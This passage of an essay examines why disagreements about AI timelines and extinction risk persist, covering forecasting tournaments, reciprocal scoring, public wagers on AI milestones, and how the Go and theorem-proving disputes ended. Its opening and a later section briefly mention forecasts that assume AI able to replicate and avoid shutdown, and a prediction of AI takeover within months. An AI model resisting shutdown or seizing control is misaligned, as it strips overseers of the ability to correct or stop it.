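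This explanation fits the results best. If the groups differed only about facts, they should agree once they assume the same facts. But even when both assumed that METR had found AI able to replicate and avoid shutdown, their median forecasts were 25% and 1%. In the 2022 tournament, experts also gave higher chances of extinction than superforecasters did for every threat, including nuclear war and disease, though the difference was largest for AI. That suggests either that the two groups generally reason differently or that people who find a threat alarming go to work on it.

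A better test would ask the same 22 people about another question on which a theoretical argument conflicts with historical base rates, and which will be settled within two years. If they split into the same groups, a difference in outlook would be the more likely cause of their original disagreement. The answer would also show whether relying on theory or on base rates had produced better forecasts, at least on that question.

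A simpler reason for the deadlock is that talking about 2100 produces almost no new evidence about it. Scientists who collaborate with their opponents can run an experiment together, and even they don't often change each other's minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of responses to a question about changed beliefs reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Eight weeks of conversation should probably have changed people's beliefs less than that, so the small shifts of 2023 are unsurprising by this standard.

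### Paying people to predict each other

Participants in these debates also had little to lose by keeping their opinions, since nobody will score a forecast about 2100 soon enough to hurt their reputations. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

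Reciprocal scoring is a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. An organiser forms two skilled groups that can't communicate, asks both the same question, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median. If m is that median and x is the person's answer, the penalty might be (x − m)². The hope is that forecasters who know only that the other group is careful and well informed will do best by working out what the evidence supports, since the other group is presumably doing the same.

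But the incentive is to predict opinion, which can differ from the truth. Suppose a forecaster believes that general AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 but expects the other group's median to be 15%. If the median is 15%, the penalty for saying 40% is 0.25², or about 0.06, and there is no penalty for saying 15%. So the forecaster scores better by saying 15% and keeping the 40% private. The LEAP panelists who forecast their own panel's vote had the same incentive.

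If everyone reasons this way, the groups can agree on a number that nobody believes. Everyone might privately believe 40%, assume the others believe 15%, and announce 15%. They would all get a perfect score, which would seem to confirm that 15% was right. The organiser can reduce this danger by asking each person for both their own belief and their prediction of the other group's median. But payment can depend only on the prediction, so people again have no financial incentive to report their own belief truthfully.

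The choice of groups creates another problem. If the sceptics of 2023 had to predict the concerned group's median, they could write down 25% without believing it. That would be a good test of whether they understood their opponents, but it would provide no evidence about AI. If the organiser instead draws both groups from the same pool, they will share the pool's mistakes. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad gold that AI won in 2025. Two separate groups of them would probably have predicted each other's forecasts very well, and reciprocal scoring would have given them high scores despite the mistake.

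An organiser can look for such failures on questions settled within a year or two by paying some forecasters for matching the other group's forecasts and others for matching the outcome, then comparing their accuracy. That comparison isn't available in the forecasters' lifetimes for a question about 2100, so two groups could keep agreeing on the wrong number and being paid in full for it.

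## Bets between people who disagree

A bet pays people for being right, unlike reciprocal scoring, which pays them for matching an opinion. Before two people can bet, they have to agree on the wording, a date, a judge and what the loser will pay, whereas a debate can go on for years without any of these.

Such bets need careful wording, as one from August 2026 shows. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and an ally that American real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) names the government series that will settle it. Growth counts only above the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession won't count. The population includes only humans, in case official statistics start counting AI systems. If the figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties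 will wait for the government's third estimate. A neutral arbiter will rule on any dispute.

### What the stakes reveal

MacAskill will pay Moll $10,000 if the growth never comes, and Moll will pay MacAskill $40,000 if it does. Suppose MacAskill gives the growth a probability of p. He expects to gain $40,000 × p and lose $10,000 × (1 − p), so the bet is worth taking for him if p is above 20%, and for Moll if his own probability is below 20%.

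The agreement calls 20% the "implied probability", but neither man has to believe it. MacAskill might think 25% or 90%, and Moll 19% or zero. We could narrow these ranges if we knew which odds they would have refused. If MacAskill had turned down a bet at 2 to 1, where he would need 33% to break even, his probability would lie between 20% and 33%.

The table applies the same calculation to four other bets. In each row, the person who expects the event comes first.

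| Bettors | Event | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even probability | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Kapor, 2002 | A computer passes a long Turing test | End of 2029 | $10,000 each | 50% | Open |
| Barnett and Caplan, 2023 | AI gets an A on five of Caplan's six latest midterm exams | January 2029 | $500 each | 50% | Open |
| Brundage and Marcus, 2024 | AI can do eight of ten listed tasks | End of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% | Open |
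| Besiroglu and Litt, 2025 | AI writes number theory papers good enough for a top journal | March 2030 | $250 against $750 | 25% | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
| MacAskill and Moll, 2026 | American output per person grows 15% in a year | End of 2033 | $10,000 against $40,000 | 20% | Open |

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, seems to be at least 91% sure he will win. Marcus's acceptance of the bet reveals little about his beliefs, because almost anyone could take his side without expecting to lose money on average. Marcus and Brundage warn readers of *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They have also promised to give their stakes to charity whoever wins, so the winner gains only the right to choose the charity. Someone who would have given the money away anyway would lose little by exaggerating their confidence.

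### From the Turing test to number theory

The oldest of these bets has the most demanding test. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, published their rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, spending two hours on each candidate, according to the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money. That makes 24 hours of interviews, whereas Turing had asked for five minutes. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

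In 2014 some people said that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. By September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85% chance of winning the bet. He could still lose if a machine is able to pass but nobody organises the interviews in time.

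AI progress researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu began by betting against rapid progress. In 2022 they offered to bet at even odds that at most one of several milestones would occur by January 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists some of them, including a score above 80% on every subject in the MMLU benchmark and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. One bettor on their side later expected to lose and wrote on Manifold that "my AI timelines were simply too long". He admitted that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones and that past trends already pointed to a loss.

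By January 2023 Barnett was betting on AI against Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* described how a newer model did much better within months. In a news report preserved by News Sniffer, Caplan spoke of his "surprise and no small dismay". The bet covers six exams, so this one didn't settle it, but by February 2025 traders gave Caplan only a 7% chance of winning.

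Caplan has not given up his larger view that the world economy will carry on much as before, and he can consistently hold it while believing that AI will pass his exams. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes his later wager with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, and otherwise pays $1,000. Quadrupling would take growth of about 7% a year for twenty years.

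#### Olympiad gold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet their reputations instead of money. They had argued at length about how abruptly AI would advance, and looked for something they could test. Christiano recorded the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance, and Christiano 8%, that an AI built before one of the next four International Mathematical Olympiads would win a gold medal there. Christiano's figure was close to the one that experts gave for 2025 in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

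By early 2025, some traders thought a new model's score on the 2024 problems should count, since Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano replied on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records that OpenAI's model then solved five of the six 2025 problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

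The result favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano had also said in advance that if he lost, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Both changes roughly double the odds, which is consistent with 2 to 1 evidence.

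Few other bettors have been so clear about what a loss would mean. But Christiano also wrote that the bet had little bearing on the deeper dispute, because the two of them expected similar methods to work in mathematics. By the time the result came in, one reader of the thread had lost track of the original disagreement. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the medal showed little new, because in May a Google model had already solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad. Anyone following the subject closely should have revised their views mostly before the contest.

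#### Litt concedes early

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made his bet in March 2025, when he thought people were exaggerating what AI could do. He expected it to do high-quality research "probably in the next couple of decades". *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) describes the test, which requires AI to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* without detailed guidance, using up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge, and Caplan grades the exams in his own bet, so in both cases the believer relies on the doubter's honesty.

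Litt has justified that trust. In a February 2026 post, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he expected to lose and had misjudged even existing models. He conceded in August, more than three years early, after OpenAI released ten new results. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he said that no AI had yet met the condition but that one would very soon.

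Litt had expected that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models were doing excellent work in a small part of mathematics, using superhuman skills to make up for the human ones they lacked. His larger view has also changed, and *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) starts from the premise that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all of the subject. He changed his mind because of the models' results, but the bet required him to say so publicly.

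#### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage agreed that an AI able to do eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They didn't say what a failure would show. The tasks include following a film's plot, learning a new video game, writing a legal brief without invented cases and translating proofs into a form a computer can check. Three others are to write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and to make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. To win, Brundage needs AI to do at least one of those three, even if it can do the other seven.

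In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. This year's AI work in mathematics has probably improved Brundage's chances on the discovery task, though the Riemann proof had too much human guidance to be a good candidate. The judges' broad discretion makes a fair result more likely but also makes the result harder to predict.

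### A clear result that settled little

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon (not Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer) offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had warned that population growth would bring famine and scarcity, accepted with two colleagues. Ehrlich's side chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the period from September 1980 to September 1990. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal, and the loser would pay the change in their total price, allowing for inflation. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

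Nobody disputed the result, but neither Ehrlich nor Simon changed his mind. Ehrlich had cared about metal prices only as a sign of environmental decline. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a new bet on fifteen other trends, such as global temperature and cropland per person. Simon refused because he thought these measured the state of the environment rather than how well people lived.

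Simon was also lucky in his decade. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later applied the same terms to other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 60% of them. This doesn't show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity, because recessions, wars and new mines can all move prices for a decade. Suppose people who believe scarcity is growing expect prices to rise in 70% of decades, and people who disagree expect a rise in 50%. A fall is then 1.7 times as likely under the second view as under the first (50% against 30%). The result of one bet is weak evidence when prices vary this much between decades, even though having a winner made the bet look decisive.

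### Why bets on general AI are hard to price

A bet on general AI may take decades to pay. Suppose two people each put $1,000 into an account that earns nothing for ten years, although they could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Each stake would otherwise have grown to about $1,630. The winner collects $2,000, so each person has to be at least 81% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. Someone who gives general AI by 2036 a 70% chance and someone who gives it 30% disagree sharply, but neither should take the bet. Unequal stakes don't help, because however the stakes are split, the two probabilities have to differ by at least 63 percentage points for both people to expect more than they could earn elsewhere.

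This also distorts market prices. One trader in Christiano's thread thought the market was far too confident of an olympiad gold. He bet the price down from 58% to 40% but complained that his money would be stuck for years. A reply on the site's behalf suggested interest-free loans, among other remedies. If traders stop betting before the price reaches what they believe, it's a poor measure of their beliefs. (He would have lost on this one anyway.)

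MacAskill and Moll avoid the problem by keeping their money until the bet settles. They adjust the stakes for inflation and rely on each other's reputation for payment. But they can't fix how much the money will matter to the winner. After a year of 15% growth, MacAskill might be so much richer that an extra dollar would matter only a quarter as much to him. He would then need 40,000 × ¼ × p to exceed 10,000 × (1 − p), which raises his break-even probability from 20% to 50%. Someone in his position who put the probability at 40% would refuse the bet, and it would be a mistake to take that refusal as a sign of doubt.

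The adjustment can also go the other way. If MacAskill wins, Moll must give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. If money for that work were worth twice as much during explosive growth, MacAskill would break even at 11%. But the money might come too late to do any good.

### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a worse problem, since they can't collect their winnings if they are right. Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this with a bet they made in January 2017, which is still open. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

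Let p be the probability that the world ends first. Without interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 now and expects to repay 200 × (1 − p), so he breaks even at 50%. But he has the use of the money for thirteen years. If it earns a yearly return of r above inflation, he breaks even when

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p), or p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

At 2% a year, $100 grows to $129 and the break-even probability falls to 35%. At 5%, it grows to $189 and the probability falls to about 6%. Above roughly 5.5%, Yudkowsky would make money even if the world survived. A commenter at Econlib (2017) remarked that without the public debate, the bet was just a loan.

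The same formula applies to Caplan, who should lend only if he thinks the risk is below the break-even figure for the return he could get elsewhere. If both men could earn 2%, their bet would show that Yudkowsky put the probability above 35% and Caplan put it below. If Yudkowsky had been paying off high-interest credit card debt, his taking the bet would show nothing about his view of AI.

Yudkowsky's own explanation for the bet was the two men's betting records, not interest rates. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, including one that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky wanted to take advantage of both records by having Caplan bet that the world would survive.

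## How disputes about AI have ended

The match that lost Yudkowsky his 2016 bet also ended a long argument about when computers would beat the best human players at the board game Go. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but a Go player typically has around 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a formula to judge who was winning. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. By 2014 programs could beat a professional who gave them a four-stone head start. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs, told *Wired* that winning without the head start was perhaps ten years away.

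In May 2014, Rémi Coulom guessed that a computer would beat a top Go player in about ten years. It happened 22 months later, in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Coulom's guess was still reasonable. If ten years was his median and the chance of a first win was the same each year, a win that soon had about a 12% chance.

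Most people changed their minds about AlphaGo during its week-long match against Lee Sedol. DeepMind had announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0, but Lee thought those games were well below his level and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, held out longer. He said AlphaGo couldn't beat him, but lost 3–0 to an improved version in May 2017. Anyone can now repeat the test against a free program such as KataGo.

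The match settled whether Go programs can beat a champion under ordinary conditions, but people still disagree about whether they understand the game. In 2022, researchers trained a second program to look for weaknesses in KataGo and found that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a loop. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned to exploit this and won 14 games out of 15.

### Proving major theorems

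Herbert Simon expected a computer to prove an important new theorem by 1967. At the end of 2024, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed thought AI would need about thirty years to solve a famous open problem. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 showed that the researchers' forecast had been far too cautious.

That problem had unusually good resolution criteria. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, published a statement by the mathematician Charles Fefferman listing four results, any one of which would count as a solution. Two of them allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's model proved that a fluid's motion under such a force can break down in finite time, and Aaronson noted a week later that the case without a force was still open. Without Fefferman's list, people might still be arguing about which case was the real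 problem.

The proof is 166 pages long, and Aaronson doubted that any human had yet read and understood it. But the model had also checked it with Lean, a proof checker that anyone can run. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches Fefferman's, which is much less work than reading the proof. Few people could repeat the discovery, since Aaronson estimates that the computing cost $15 million or more.

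Within days, mathematicians who were angry with the AI companies had accepted what the models could do. In a declaration published by Tao (2026) in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize, criticised the companies but granted that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many areas of mathematics. Their concession is more credible than praise from an AI company, because poor results would have made their case easier. In the same month, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president to declare an AI "emergency". The Society's response involved a conference, and Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, wonders whether that was what the 42 had wanted.

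People went on arguing about credit and importance. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work differs substantially from that of the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two long-standing critics of the AI industry, maintained that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they had looked (Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*). They may be right about some of the results, but a lack of novelty would not make the proofs incorrect.

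### Whether the proofs bring general AI near

Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Kokotajlo and Erdil debated, drew a much larger conclusion from the same proofs. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

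He was impressed by the speed of the change. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won olympiad gold, and in September 2026 one solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours. Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but points out that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities.

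He then argues that AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, so a proof without new ideas may disappoint them. An AI company wants a training recipe that works and doesn't much care why it works. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers already had its main ingredient, a technique called attention. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining known ideas.

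The example is less helpful than it looks, because we now know which combination worked. In 2015 researchers had countless others to try, and they had to train a model to test each one. A new recipe may also look good in small experiments and fail in a large one, so Patel's conclusion, like Yudkowsky's, depends on how easily AI research can be checked.

Ramez Naam argued against runaway improvement in AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026), less than three weeks after the Navier–Stokes result. The owner of the blog that published it introduces him as someone who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power and batteries long before most people. So we can't predict which side a person will take on AI from their good record on other technologies.

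### Who changed their minds, and why

Patel has kept more of his old view than his headline suggests. One reader, Jim, told him that anyone who used AI in a real job would know it wasn't as good as he claimed. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had been arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still thinks it naive to expect a model like GPT-6 to automate all office work, but he no longer assumes that AI would need those abilities before it could transform AI research.

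Several others moved in the same direction that month. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Christiano, who lost the olympiad bet to Yudkowsky, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates.

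These four judgments are only partly independent. Mowshowitz presents the reassessments by Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project as responses to METR's report on Anthropic, and Patel thanks Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. If METR's estimate is too high, several of these people will have made the same mistake for the same reason. Patel also cites other evidence: the OpenAI researchers who use coding agents most went from spending about $1,000 a day on them to over $7,000 in one summer, and Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. But the spending figure measures how much researchers use AI, not how much they gain from it, and both figures come from companies that sell AI.

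De Neufville reversed his view of AI forecasters in August, but he thinks he was probably right a year earlier, when he wrote that they couldn't compete with the best people. He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge until they solved open mathematical problems. He also now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he had supposed. People rely on it partly because they lack the time for a full analysis, while an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, the system he works with read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

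In 2009 Aaronson said on a podcast with Yudkowsky that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. He concedes in *On being wrong about AI* that he was wrong not to consider more seriously that AI might start to transform civilisation within a decade.

Forecasters have moved towards later dates too. Greenblatt pushed his forecast back in August 2025, and the AI Futures Project did the same around the start of 2026, when Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. The new outlook put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence closer to 2034, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. Newspapers covered the change, including the Irish Examiner, which used the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

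By April the group was moving its dates forward again, and in November Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. He gave reasons each time, and people should change their forecasts when they see new evidence, but such reversals are a sign that the dispute isn't over. After the match in Seoul, players who had accepted that a machine could beat a champion didn't start doubting it again a year later.

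### A panel that mostly stayed put

A list of people who changed their minds about AI exaggerates how much opinion has moved, because people who kept their views have no change to write about. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking LEAP's panelists twice, in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026, how likely AI was to reach each level of a scale of technological importance by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

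| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier rating. Among the rest, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a point and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a point. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. If noise pushes as many people up as down and explains all 29 falls, about 11 of the rises reflect a real change.

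One point is a wide margin, however. It separates electricity from agriculture, so a panelist could become much more impressed by AI and still count among the 74%. Smaller movements did add up. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, and the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17. So the two groups came closer in nine months of watching AI develop, whereas the 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned participants had barely moved either side. (The questions were different, and the superforecasters here began much closer to the experts.)

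The second survey also closed four months before the Navier–Stokes solution, so it didn't measure how the panel reacted to the results that changed Patel's mind.

### What ended the arguments about Go and theorems

Five conditions could plausibly help a dispute to end, and the argument about general AI meets few of them.

| Condition | Go | Major theorems | General AI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides accept the outcome | Yes | Yes, for correctness | No agreed sign of nearness |
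| Anyone can repeat the check | Yes, with free programs | Yes, with Lean | Partly; much of METR's evidence is secret |
| The result comes within people's careers | Yes | Yes | For the earliest dates only |
| Few side assumptions | Yes | Yes | No |
| People recorded predictions beforehand | A few did | Many did, in surveys | Some did, often without probabilities |

With so few cases, we can't isolate the effect of each condition, but other disputes show what happens when one is missing. The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich met four of the five conditions but changed neither man's mind, because drawing conclusions about the state of the planet from metal prices required too many side assumptions. Drawing conclusions about general AI from a proof has the same weakness.

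A dispute in mathematics lasted for years because there was no machine-checked version of the proof to show who was right. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released a proof, hundreds of pages long, of the abc conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The proof relied on a theory he had invented. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix said that a crucial step failed, and Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood it. They disagreed even though both sides were experts and agreed about what a proof had to show.

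Recorded predictions seem to matter less for ending a dispute than for working out afterwards who was wrong. Few people had put a probability on AlphaGo's victory, and the argument stopped anyway.

Dividing the dispute about general AI into narrow questions like these would help to end it, but every narrow answer leaves an argument about what it implies, as Go did. Some narrow questions also don't divide the camps. Erdil told Patel that he expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Anyone could check the prediction about games, but Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year. He presumably expects AI to do both, so success would hardly favour either man's view.

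### Persuasion or replacement

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas gain acceptance because their opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with them. If he was right, the present camps might never agree, and the dispute would end only when other people replaced them.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for this effect in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* Among nearly 13,000 eminent life scientists in the United States, they found 452 who had died while still active in research. They identified the small subfields these scientists had worked in using the method that PubMed, a database of medical papers, uses to suggest related articles. They compared those subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

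When dominant scientists died, their former collaborators published much less in the subfield. Everyone else published about 8% more, which made up for the loss within roughly five years. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from people new to the subfield. Fewer newcomers entered where the dead scientist's collaborators had influence over journals and grants. The evidence suggests that a dominant scientist can discourage newcomers without doing anything in particular to stop them.

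But 8% is a modest effect, and the study counts papers and citations rather than opinions. A field could gain new authors after a death even if everyone already in it kept their beliefs, or many had changed them years before. A study of opinions gives Planck less support. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, found that about three-quarters of the British scientists they examined had accepted evolution within ten years of Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it.

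The study of deaths applies only partly to AI. No single person dominates the question of when general AI will arrive as a leading biologist can dominate a subfield. Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, disagree about it in public. Newcomers can also get funding from companies and investors without older professors' approval. Five years is also too long to wait for anyone who thinks the question will be settled in 2027.

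AI researchers have also changed their methods quickly, without a new generation having to replace the old one. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Within two years nearly all the leading entrants were using neural networks, including people who had spent their careers on other methods. The contest gave researchers a shared test with a clear winner, and they could run the new method themselves.

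Replacement can still happen without anyone dying, because the field is growing. If it grows by 20% a year and nobody leaves, 60% of its members will be new after five years. If 30% of the original members and 60% of the newcomers think general AI is near, the overall share rises from 30% to 48% even though nobody has been persuaded. A survey that questions different people each time can't distinguish this from people changing their minds, and most of AI Impacts' respondents in 2022 had not taken part in 2016. LEAP can distinguish them because it questions the same people repeatedly, and the rise among its superforecasters came from individuals who changed their answers.
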